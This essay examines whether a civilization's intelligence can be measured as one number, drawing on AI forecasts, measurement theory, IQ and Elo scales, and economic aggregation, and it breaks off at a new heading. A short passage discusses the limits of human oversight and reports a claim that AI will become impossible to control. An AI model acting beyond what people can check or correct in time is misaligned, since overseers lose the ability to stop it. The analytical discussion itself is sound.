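# Measuring the Intelligence of a Whole Civilization as One Number

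## What it means to say a civilization is N times smarter

The aggregate intelligence of a civilization is its ability, as a whole, to solve problems and reach goals. A civilization here means all people together with their tools, stored knowledge, institutions and AI systems. Psychologists have tests for single people and engineers have tests for single AI models, but no test for a civilization has won general acceptance. Some forecasters still treat intelligence as a quantity that one can add up across people and machines and then multiply. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted a billionfold gain by 2045, and Elon Musk has forecast since 2024 that AI will soon exceed the intelligence of all humans combined.

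### The forecasts and their dates

Musk stated the forecast most plainly in a March 2024 post, which the news site Inquirer quoted in *Elon Musk* (2024): "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined." Reports differ on what he predicted a month later in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management. According to Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, Musk expected AI to be smarter than every human on earth within five years. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* reports that he said the "total amount of sentient compute" would exceed all humans in five years. These are different forecasts, because a machine that is smarter than each person individually may still be less capable than ten thousand people working together, and a stock of computers can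 carry out more operations than all human brains without outperforming anyone at any task.

Musk's later predictions again compared AI with the combined intelligence of all humans. On the All-In podcast in September 2025, he gave the date as 2030 (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2025). Fortune (2026) quoted him in January: "I'm confident that by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined." In June 2026 he posted that "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years" (MITSMR Middle East, *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*). In July he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years" (Ingham, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, 2026).

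The predicted date slipped modestly, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031, over 28 months, so it stayed roughly five years away. None of these dates has arrived. The companion forecast, of an AI smarter than any single human, moved from 2025 to 2026, and whether it has come true depends on which tasks one picks. Morris complains that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell. More basically, none of these statements includes a test that would show, in 2031, whether he was right.

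Kurzweil prefers to describe future intelligence as a multiple of today's. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts machine intelligence "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today" in 2045, when he expects technical progress to outrun unaided human understanding. The book's accompanying Q&A also mentions a future civilization "with its intelligence multiplied trillions-fold". In an April 2009 Big Think interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he applied the billion to "our human machine civilization", and he told WNYC Studios why he counts the machines: "Our tools are part of who we are." *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a smaller figure for 2045, "many millions-fold", but that figure describes the minds of people who have connected their brains to computers, so it does not strictly lower his earlier prediction.

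The billion comes from an argument by Kurzweil, which AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed in its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates that one human brain is worth about 10^16 calculations per second, and all living people about 10^26. He expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, it makes a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines would perform a billion times as many calculations per second as all living people. AI Impacts objects that the calculation uses one year's production instead of the total in service, and that some advantages of machines over brains do not amount to an advantage overall. A larger gap is that the billion counts only operations. Kurzweil calls the software of intelligence "even more critical" than the hardware,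 but the calculation includes no factor for software.

Musk compares AI with people, whereas Kurzweil in 2009 compared a civilization with its own past. One could convert between the two if intelligence added up like weight, which is doubtful. Under that assumption, on the day AI equalled all humans combined, people and AI together would have twice the intelligence of people alone, so Musk's forecast would give N = 2, far below a billion. One user who replied to the June post, quoted by MITSMR Middle East, compared it to saying that the sum of all mammal intelligence exceeds the sum of all human intelligence, and called it "Possibly true but meaningless." The mammal total must be larger because humans are mammals, but mice and cattle add nothing to what mammals can collectively design or prove.

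### Five readings of one sentence

Suppose someone announces that a civilization has become ten times smarter. The sentence can mean at least five things:

1. More thinkers: ten times as many minds, each as able as before.
2. Faster thinkers: the same number of minds, each doing in a day what used to take ten.
3. Better thinkers: minds that solve problems which earlier minds could not have solved in any practical amount of time.
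4. Better-organized thinkers: the same minds at the same speed, with institutions and habits of sharing work that waste less of their effort.
5. Greater results: ten times as many discoveries, cures, goods or solved problems, from whatever cause.

Number, speed, quality and organization are causes, which may or may not produce results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished among these causes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and described three forms that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take.

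EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, in organism.earth's collection of quotes from the book, is a computer emulation of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Adding intellects or organizing them better can improve it, so this form covers both the first and the fourth meaning on the list. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The model for it is the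 difference between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not complete a tax return even if they had more time or there were more of them.

Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run they might all manage the same tasks. In the short run they are good at different things, and being N times smarter means something different for each. In *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace compares intelligence with baking: a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. In her example of finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one, unless they have a clever way of dividing the search. She makes no such comparison for quality, because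 it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". "Ten times" therefore has a plain meaning for the number of minds and for their speed, even if the benefit is hard to predict, but someone has to define it before applying it to the quality of their thinking.

Serious definitions tend to mix these readings. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines artificial superintelligence through an imagined contest. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it should need a tenth of the time or less. This threshold combines number, organization, speed and results. The paper also makes a claim about numbers alone. If the trends of the past decade continued for another, the computing power available to AI, after allowing for better algorithms,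 would grow by a factor of ten billion. People could then run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are humans. Genewein and colleagues add that larger models may use up much of the gain, as may research. Even without those deductions, ten billion copies of a present-day system would increase only the number of thinkers.

The weakest step is the one from more thinkers to more results. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If he is right, more brain power of any kind should lead to faster progress. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* used history to argue the opposite, saying that the world may have a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as in the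 eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. By the same commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The count is informal, and other commenters attributed the decline to earlier scientists having already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. Under either explanation, a civilization could be much smarter as measured by its number of thinkers but hardly smarter as measured by its results.

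### Capacity, benchmarks, FLOP and oversight

An older ambiguity underlies the five readings, because "intelligence" can mean either capacity or results. Capacity is what a mind or a group could do if given a problem and adequate means, while results are what it has in fact done. A team of vaccine researchers with no laboratory has capacity but few results, and a lucky prospector has results but little capacity. Capacity also doesn't guarantee good results for the people concerned. Bostrom warns, in a passage that organism.earth reproduces, that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be better off, or even wiser.

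Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told PYMNTS in 2024 that whether Musk is right depends on how intelligence is defined. If it means skill at using learned information in new situations, he thought AI was already better than almost everyone, but if it requires self-awareness, he saw no progress in fifty years. Aggregate intelligence is defined here as solving problems and reaching goals, so it does not take consciousness into account.

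Tools make it hard to separate capacity from results, because earlier results become tools for later work. A chemist with modern software can do things that an equally gifted chemist of 1950 could not. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold "a moving target" for this reason, and they point out that humans could count as superintelligent at any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. To avoid this, they allow their imagined experts only the technology of 2010. Any comparison of AI with "humanity" needs a similar rule about which tools the humans may use, and Musk's forecasts don't include one.

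A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. The score is usually the share of tasks that an AI model gets right, so it cannot exceed 100 percent however capable the model is. People use the model's score on those tasks to infer how well it would do on others.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and total FLOP measures the amount of calculation in a job such as training a model. Since better algorithms get the same result from fewer steps, researchers also use effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Converting Musk's forecast into FLOP also requires an estimate of a human brain's computation in the same unit.

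Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI systems do, understand it well enough to notice what is wrong, and correct or stop a system in time. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that people and their tools can oversee. Ingham reports that Musk told The Economist that rival AI companies could do some of the checking better than governments if they had "a week or two to review a new model". That may be long enough to examine one model before its release, but it doesn't help with an action that the model completes in a second. Organizations in particular react slowly unless they have done their thinking beforehand. In Grace's example in *Superintelligence 5*, a shop employee can try to stop a thief at once, but the company's own thinking went into the procedures that put the employee there, perhaps over months or years.

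In August 2026 Musk went further and told employees that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, according to a report in The Information. He gave this as a reason for his company to build such AI before others do. Landymore (2026), who relays the report with some scorn in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, reasonably asks why it should matter who builds it first if nobody can keep control. The prediction about control also does not follow from the one about the sum of human intelligence. A few people with limited hours oversee an AI system, which could do more than they can check long before it exceeded humanity as a whole. It could also exceed humanity at proving theorems and still produce proofs that a simple program can check.

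### An order for judging a claim

The choice of reading matters in practice because AI companies and governments are now discussing limits defined relative to human ability. A billion copies of a mediocre model would exceed a limit on the number of thinkers but stay far below a limit on their quality, while a single very capable model running slowly on one machine would do the opposite.

Somebody who has to judge a claim that AI or a civilization is N times smarter can take it in this order:

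1. Meaning: which of the five readings does the claimant intend, and compared with whom, using what tools?
2. Scale: does the quantity support "times" at all, or only "more" and "less"?
3. Addition: by what rule does the claimant combine different skills, and different minds, into one total?
4. Reading: which observation (computation, group tests, economic output, solved problems) gives the number, and does it match the meaning?
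5. Comparison with oversight: how much of the AI activity behind the number can people check, understand and correct in time?

Musk's June post doesn't define what it means for a civilization to be N times smarter. Kurzweil's figure of a billion is better defined, since anyone can count operations per second and add them up, but interpreting it as intelligence means using a count of operations as a proxy for the ability to solve problems.

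## Choosing a scale on which "N times" has a meaning

Unlike Kurzweil's count of operations, most measures of intelligence are scores, and a score of 200 need not mean twice as much of anything as a score of 100. Whether it does depends on the rule used to assign the numbers. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens classified the possible rules in 1946, and his classification is still the usual starting point.

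### Four kinds of scale

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure human sensation. One member held that a law linking the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause had no meaning until someone explained what adding two sensations would be. Stevens (1946), replying in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought the dispute was about the word "measurement". He took it to cover any assignment of numerals to things by a consistent rule, and he sorted the rules by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

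| Scale | Example | Changes that do no harm | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | numbers on football shirts | swapping any two numbers | same or different |
| Ordinal | hardness of minerals | anything that keeps the order | more or less |
| Interval | degrees Celsius, calendar dates | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | also: this gap equals that gap |
| Ratio | length, weight | multiplying by a positive constant | also: twice as much |

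A claim about the things being measured has to stay true after any harmless change of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example of a claim that fails this test, which is that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of 1.6, and in kelvins they are about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1. Of the three scales, only Kelvin has a zero that wasn't chosen for convenience, so only its ratio describes how hot one object is relative to the other.

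By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if one can add a constant to every value and the scale still serves its purpose. Anyone who says that a civilization has become ten times smarter therefore needs to explain what zero intelligence would be and why no one can move that point.

A ratio scale doesn't require a way to physically combine the things being measured. The physicist Norman Campbell, on the same committee, had insisted on such an operation, like laying rods end to end. Stevens disagreed and gave the example of a loudness scale on which listeners had judged the ratios between pairs of tones. Later theorists supported him on whether physical combination is necessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they showed how to build additive scales for two quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, from their joint effect on a third. So the lack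 of a way to physically combine minds doesn't rule out a ratio scale of intelligence, but somebody still has to supply another operation that shows when two ratios of intelligence are equal.

Statisticians have criticized Stevens's classification for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it as a guide for statistical software because they think this ignores both the old criticisms and newer ways of analysing data. Stevens conceded that researchers often get fruitful results from averages that his rules forbid. This dispute is about which calculations an analyst may try. It doesn't affect the requirement of a true zero, which is the only part of the classification that "N times" depends on.

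### Why IQ 200 is not twice IQ 100

An IQ score places a person within a population. Test publishers give the test to a large sample, set the average at 100, and usually make each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) worth 15 points. A score of 130 puts someone in about the top 2 percent. Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that this does not make the person "30% smarter" than someone at 100, because the scores have meaning only in relation to other people.

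Changing the scale of an IQ test changes the ratio between two people's scores, even though the people stay the same. Suppose the publisher had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100 points. The person at 130 would now have 700 and the person at 100 would have 500, so the first would look 40 percent smarter rather than 30. In standard deviations from the average, they would score 2 and 0, and the ratio would be undefined.

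An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one person in 76 billion would reach it, so we would not expect to find anyone with that score among the about 8 billion people alive. A score of 200 therefore indicates how rare a person's rank is, not that they have twice the average person's intelligence.

It is doubtful even that equal gaps in IQ represent equal differences in intelligence. Haier warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. On the bell curve, the first moves a person past 8 percent of the population and the second past about half a percent. He nevertheless calls IQ an interval scale, which seems inconsistent with his warning, since an interval scale is supposed to have equal gaps. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, regard such scores as ordinal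 at best. Stevens had classed them as ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". None of them treats IQ as a ratio scale.

According to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Alfred Binet, who created the first widely used intelligence test, knew that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence but thought it as good as a measure for practical purposes. He wanted to find schoolchildren with an intellectual disability, and a ranking is enough for that.

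An IQ ranking is useless for a whole civilization because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update their samples, so humanity could improve enormously and still average 100. Scoring people today against an earlier sample avoids this and reveals the Flynn effect, the slow rise in test scores over generations. But the gain is measured in standard deviations of the earlier population, and that scale has no zero, so "N times" still has no meaning on it.

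Haier wrote in 2014 that no ratio scale of intelligence existed. He hoped for one based on the brain or on the speed of mental processing, and cited the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to time people's responses in milliseconds. Time in milliseconds is a ratio scale, so someone who responds in 300 milliseconds takes half as long as someone who responds in 600. But calling the faster person twice as intelligent also requires a theory of what intelligence is.

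### One improvement, several multiples

AI researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess, to rate game-playing programs and, increasingly, general models. Leaving draws aside, the predicted odds that one player beats another are 10^(d/400), where d is the first player's rating minus the second's.

Suppose a chess player's Elo rating rises from 2000 to 2400. The rating is now 1.2 times what it was, but the odds of beating any given opponent are ten times what they were. Against an opponent rated 2000, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, so the chance of winning rises from 50 to 91 percent. Against one rated 2800, they go from 1:100 to 1:10, and the chance rises from 1 to 9 percent. If the chess federation added 1,000 points to every rating, these predictions would stay the same, but the factor of 1.2 would shrink to 1.13. By Stevens's test, Elo is an interval scale, and the factor of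 1.2 depends on where its inventor happened to put the zero. The factor of ten doesn't depend on the zero, but it describes only the odds in one game, and we don't have to accept that ten times the odds means ten times the skill.

Reliability is more troublesome, because two different multiples pass the test. A system that improves from getting 90 percent of its tasks right to 99 percent succeeds 1.1 times as often and makes a tenth as many errors. Stevens later put probabilities and counts in a separate class, absolute scales, whose numbers cannot be changed at all, so neither figure depends on a choice of units. They describe different things. A customer who pays for each finished task gets 10 percent more of them, while an editor who has to find and fix the mistakes has a tenth as many to fix. If a job consists of a hundred such tasks and fails when any one of them fails, and the failures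 are independent, the chance of finishing it rises from about 0.003 percent to 37 percent, which is nearly 14,000 times.

"N times" has a meaning only on a ratio scale, but using a ratio scale doesn't determine N. Someone also has to specify which quantity matters and for what purpose.

Charts can conceal the choice of scale. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 88 percent on a set of visual puzzles, where its predecessor o1 had reached 32 percent. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that o3's most expensive runs used over a thousand times as much computation as o1's cheapest. The published chart showed cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right is a tenfold increase, so a thousandfold increase took up only three steps. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of a few percentage points multiplies the cost, even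 though it looks like steady progress.

### What survives a change of measure

There is no agreed quantity for intelligence in general. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, gives two reasons for this. People disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a model that doubled its abilities by using ten times the data would count as less intelligent. People also disagree about how to weight different skills. Even if everyone accepted a single ranking of AI systems from least to most intelligent, Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the ranking would not determine what number to give each system, so intelligence would still lack what he calls an agreed cardinal structure.

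*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from measurement theory. A measurement of capability has to begin with a relation that people can observe, such as one system being at least as capable as another, and then assign numbers that preserve it. That relation alone only ranks the systems. Perrier treats capability scores as interval scales, which assumes more than a ranking supports, but the zero on such a scale is still arbitrary, so the scores can't show that one system is N times as capable as another.

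Ord's simplest case shows how much hangs on this. Let A be some measure of a system's intelligence, and let it grow in proportion to its size:

dA/dt = kA

The solution is exponential growth. Now let B be the logarithm of A. Its rate of change is the rate of change of A divided by A, so

dB/dt = k

and B grows in a straight line. Nothing in the world distinguishes the two cases. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and since Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, Ord notes that one could equally announce exponential progress.

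Kurzweil's figure of a billion depends on the choice of scale. A quantity that doubles every year for thirty years grows about a billionfold, while its base-2 logarithm grows by 30. If the logarithm started at 100, it ends at 130, so the civilization is about a billion times smarter measured by the quantity itself and 1.3 times smarter measured by its logarithm. Both measures rank the years in the same order.

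Some conclusions do hold across measures, and Ord identifies one that matters for his subject. He studies AI systems that help to build their successors, and he wants to know when such a loop could produce a singularity, which for him means only that a curve rises towards infinity at a definite date. (He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity; the models would stop fitting before then.) Take dA/dt = A², whose solution is

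A = 1/(t\* − t)

A grows without limit as the time t approaches the date t\*. Its logarithm, B, obeys a different-looking equation, dB/dt = e^B, but also grows without limit by the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when, if either one grows without limit, the other does too. Whether a singularity is coming therefore doesn't depend on which of two similar measures is used, so researchers who disagree about taking logarithms can still agree about that.

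Two reasonable measures of the same system can fail to be similar. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard quantity in engineering. Let A be the average number of tasks a system completes for each one it gets wrong, counting the failed one, and let B be the share it gets right, so that

B = 1 − 1/A

With A at 10 the system is 90 percent reliable, and with A at 100 it is 99 percent reliable. If A follows the explosive curve above, then B equals 1 − (t\* − t), a straight line that reaches 100 percent at t\*. From the same data, an engineer using A would report an explosion, while a colleague using B would report slow, even improvement up to a perfect score. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. He adds that the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress based on the length of tasks a model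 can complete, behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system could have an infinite time horizon on office computer tasks and still lack creativity or be unable to learn on the job.

Measures that are similar in Ord's sense can also disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential. The function e^(e^t) grows much faster than exponentially, its logarithm grows exactly exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly, yet all three are similar. Similar measures can also disagree about finite multiples, as the billion and the 1.3 show, so Ord's result doesn't help someone judge whether a civilization is ten times smarter.

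### Rating tasks by how many people can do them

One way to get a real zero and a common unit is to count people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, rate the difficulty of a task by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. If p is that share, the level of the task is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a base that one has to choose. With B = 10, a task that everybody can do is at level 0, one that a tenth of humanity can do is at level 1, and one that a person in a thousand can do is at level 3. An AI system then gets its place from the levels of the tasks it can solve, separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.

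This is the most careful attempt yet to tie AI scores to humanity as a whole, and its main task is to find p, the share of all people who would answer a question correctly. Romero and colleagues took text-only questions from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, which includes arithmetic, anagrams and science questions. For each question, they knew how many people in the original sample had answered correctly. For example, one PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given a formula relating his steps per minute to the length of his pace, and 19 percent of the 15-year-olds who tried it succeeded. If the same share of all humanity would succeed, the question is at level 0.72; if only 5 percent would, it is at level 1.3.

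But 15-year-olds at school don't represent all of humanity, which includes toddlers, people who never went to school, and people who left it fifty years ago. To estimate how everyone would do, Romero and colleagues described the sample and the question to a language model and asked it what percentage of the world's people would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They used five models and 27 wordings of the request.

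They could check the method only where they already knew the answer. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of a single country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Assuming that the subgroup's rate holds for everyone gives an average error of about 7 points on ICAR, so the models helped there. On TIMSS the same assumption gives an error of about 13 points, so the models were no better, and their estimates tracked the true difficulties less closely than the unadjusted subgroup rates did.

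The models' TIMSS estimates also tracked the true results much better for some countries than for others. For a group that includes the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a second group, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, effectively zero. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance from the models' training data. Most of the world's population lives outside the Anglosphere, so a scale meant to represent everyone is least reliable for most people. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the last step, from the full sample to the world, also remains untested.

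The problem is worse for hard tasks. An error of 3 percentage points hardly matters if half of humanity can do something. If the true share is 1 percent, an estimate of 4 percent moves the task from level 2 to level 1.4, and an estimate of zero moves it to infinity. The largest samples here have fewer than half a million people, so even perfect data from them could not reveal a task much beyond level 5.6, and all higher levels are extrapolated.

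Another problem is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each step up the scale. Romero and colleagues graded each question using an earlier set of written guidelines, which used a base of 10. When they fitted the base to their estimates, they got about 32 for the length of a task, 5 for knowledge and 1.26 for spatial reasoning. Three steps up therefore make success about 33,000 times rarer for task length but only twice as rare for spatial reasoning. A single base clearly doesn't suit them all, though some of these fits are loose and rest on few questions.

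Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. This is partly right, because changing the base multiplies every level by the same constant, so a task at twice the level of another stays at twice the level. But part of their calibration uses a version of the formula that adds half a level to everything, which puts a task everybody can do at 0.5. Levels 4 and 2 become 4.5 and 2.5, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.8. If both versions are acceptable, the scale allows an added constant, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's terms. Using only the version without the extra half level would keep the zero. Even then, one person in a hundred can do a task at level 2 and one in ten thousand can do a task at level 4, so someone who preferred to count rarity directly could call the second task a hundred times as hard.

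For a civilization, the decisive trouble is at the top. The smallest share of humanity that can succeed at anything is one person, and with about 8 billion people alive,

L = log₁₀(8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9

The scale ends there. With the fitted bases it would end near 6.6 for length and near 99 for spatial reasoning, but the limit would still be the same single person. A task that no individual can do has p = 0, so its level is infinite. No individual can design and build an airliner or run a national vaccination campaign, but civilizations routinely do both. On this scale, all tasks that take more than one person are equally hard, however many people they take.

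The ceiling also depends on population size rather than ability. If the population grew to 80 billion with the same spread of talent, the ceiling would rise to 10.9 even though nobody had become more capable. If everyone alive became far more capable overnight, many tasks would drop to lower levels, but the ceiling would stay the same because the best person would still be one in 8 billion. Like IQ, the scale ranks individuals against their contemporaries. It can show that an AI system does what only one person in a million can do, but it can't measure what a million people can do together.

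José Hernández-Orallo, one of Romero's co-authors, has since tried to do without the human population. The test in Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, consists of sequences to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F (the initials of the chemical elements in order). It measures the difficulty of each by the effort of searching for the rule. A small language model serves as the reference. For a hint that lets it continue the sequence correctly, such as "chemical elements", one adds up how improbable the hint's words are given the visible terms, in bits, and then adds the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to work out the answer. The cheapest hint found sets the difficulty:

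Kt = min [ cost of hint + log₂(steps) ]

Each extra bit doubles the search an item requires. Twelve AI models took 51 such items, and they solved items with more bits less often (rank correlation −0.79). On the fitted curve, the success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falls below one in three at about 190 bits. The hardest item has 380 bits, which leaves room to measure stronger future systems.

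Hernández-Orallo presents the bits as a ratio scale and takes a model's ability to be the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. However, the ratios depend on the reference model. Going by the midpoints of his fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol has about 2.1 times the ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite if Qwen3-14B is the reference, and about 1.5 times if Phi-4-reasoning is. Each reference model certifies a somewhat different set of items, which may explain part of the gap. The underlying theory also gives a reason to expect such differences, because it guarantees that two reference machines agree only to within an added constant, and adding a constant changes ratios. Hernández-Orallo says he has only partially dealt with the dependence on the machine. The bits are also a logarithmic measure of search. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the two abilities are roughly 160 and 77 bits, a little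 over double, but the difference of 83 bits corresponds to about 10^25 times as much search.

Still, a scale in bits doesn't stop at human performance, and a civilization could in principle take the exam, with all its people and computers working on the same sequence. Its score would measure how well it continues sequences.

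## Adding up different skills and different minds

Continuing sequences is a small part of what a civilization does. It also grows food, treats the sick and settles disputes. Even a perfect ratio scale for each skill would produce a long list of numbers instead of one. Economists have faced the same problem since the 1940s when they try to combine lathes, lorries and office blocks into a single figure for a country's total capital.

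Suppose a country's medicine depends on two skills. Skill A is finding patterns in patient data, and skill B is examining patients at the bedside. If A improves 100-fold and B twofold, how much better has the country become at medicine?

### When one number can stand for two

Suppose that skill A is useful only where hospitals keep digital records, and let C be the amount of such records. The number of patients cured, in some convenient unit, is

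Y = A × C + B

Both skills start at 1. If C is 1, the country goes from 2 cures to 102, which is 51 times as many. If C is 0.01, it goes from 1.01 to 3, roughly a tripling. If there are no digital records, so that C is 0, it goes from 1 to 2. The combined gain in A and B therefore depends on the records.

Even a ranking can fail. Suppose a neighbouring country has A = 1 and B = 10. Without records, it cures 10 patients and the improved country cures 2. When C is 1, it cures 11 and the improved country cures 102. To match both results, a single number for "medical skill" would have to be both lower and higher for the improved country than for its neighbour.

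The economist Wassily Leontief worked out in 1947 when this trouble does not arise. Let results depend on all three quantities through some smooth function F. One can replace A and B with a subtotal S, so that

F(A, B, C) = G(S(A, B), C)

only if the trade-off between A and B is the same whatever C happens to be. The trade-off is the amount of extra B that would make up for losing a little A. In symbols,

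∂/∂C [ (∂F/∂A) / (∂F/∂B) ] = 0

Economists call this condition separability. It fails in the medical case because the trade-off equals C. If cures were instead C × √(A × B), the trade-off would be B/A, which does not depend on C, so √(A × B) would be a legitimate subtotal.

Even a total that covers a whole civilization, including its tools and digital records, requires somebody to specify a mix of problems first, because the problems a civilization faces lie outside it. A civilization with a new virus spreading through it would give up a lot of astronomy for a little more virology, while one that has just spotted an approaching asteroid would not.

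Adding up minds is also difficult because the result can depend on how skills are spread among them. Suppose each doctor works alone and cures A × B patients, where A and B are the doctor's levels of skill with data and bedside skill. Two doctors with 5 of each skill cure 25 patients each, or 50 together. If one doctor has 10 of A and none of B, and the other has the reverse, they cure nobody, although the total of each skill is the same. André Nataf proved in 1948 that total inputs determine total output, however the inputs are spread, only if each producer's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each input. For doctors, this would mean that skill with data never makes bedside skill more useful.

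Nataf's condition is so strict partly because he allowed inputs to be distributed across firms in any way, including wasteful ones. From the 1960s Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, assumed instead that workers go wherever they produce the most. Even then, if doubling all inputs doubles output, the capital of different firms adds up only if the firms' methods are identical except that a machine in one firm always counts as a fixed number of machines in another. Different kinds of labour add up only if every firm employs them in the same proportions, so no firm can specialize.

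The same conditions apply to counting an AI system as some number of human workers. The conversion is exact if the system does the work of the same number of people, say three, at every task. No single number fits a system that can do the work of a thousand people at proving theorems but can't calm a frightened patient, and a civilization of specialists falls far short of Fisher's conditions.

### How economists live with capital

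The dispute over these results lasted nearly two decades, mainly between economists in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Joan Robinson opened it in 1953 by calling the aggregate production function, a formula that calculates a country's total output from its total capital and labour, a "powerful tool of miseducation". According to *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018), the English side eventually proved its point with "ingenious, though perhaps exotic looking" examples known as re-switching.

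Paul Samuelson, from the American side, gave a simple example in 1966. A firm can make a drink in two ways. The steady method takes 7 units of labour two years before the sale. The split method takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. Since the firm pays interest on wages until the sale, the cheaper method depends on the interest rate. The split method is cheaper between 50 and 100 percent, and the steady method is cheaper above or below that range. If one method simply used more capital, firms should switch to it permanently as the interest rate fell. Here they switch and then switch back, so no ranking of the two methods by quantity of capital fits what firms do.

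Most economists went on using aggregate capital anyway. Baqaee and Farhi suggest that this was partly because they had no replacement: "you need a model to beat a model". The standard formula needed only one or two estimated numbers, at a time when data and computing power were scarce, and it proved useful. In 1971, Fisher offered a less flattering explanation for its success. He simulated economies that he knew had no true aggregate, and the formula still predicted wages well as long as labour's share of income happened to stay steady, because the steady share itself produced the good fit. In 2003, Felipe and Fisher still called the aggregation problems "insurmountable" in *Aggregation in Production Functions*.

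An intelligence index could succeed in the same way. If data skills and bedside skills had always risen together, any mixture of the two would track cures well until one rose 100-fold and the other did not.

Baqaee and Farhi keep every input in the economy separate and derive the behaviour of total output from the details of firms. This still requires assumptions about consumers. If households have different tastes, or if a household's tastes change as it gets richer, there may be no single index of what the economy produces. Similarly, no single measure of a civilization's total intelligence may work for both someone who mostly wants cures and someone who mostly wants theorems.

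### Four averages of the same two gains

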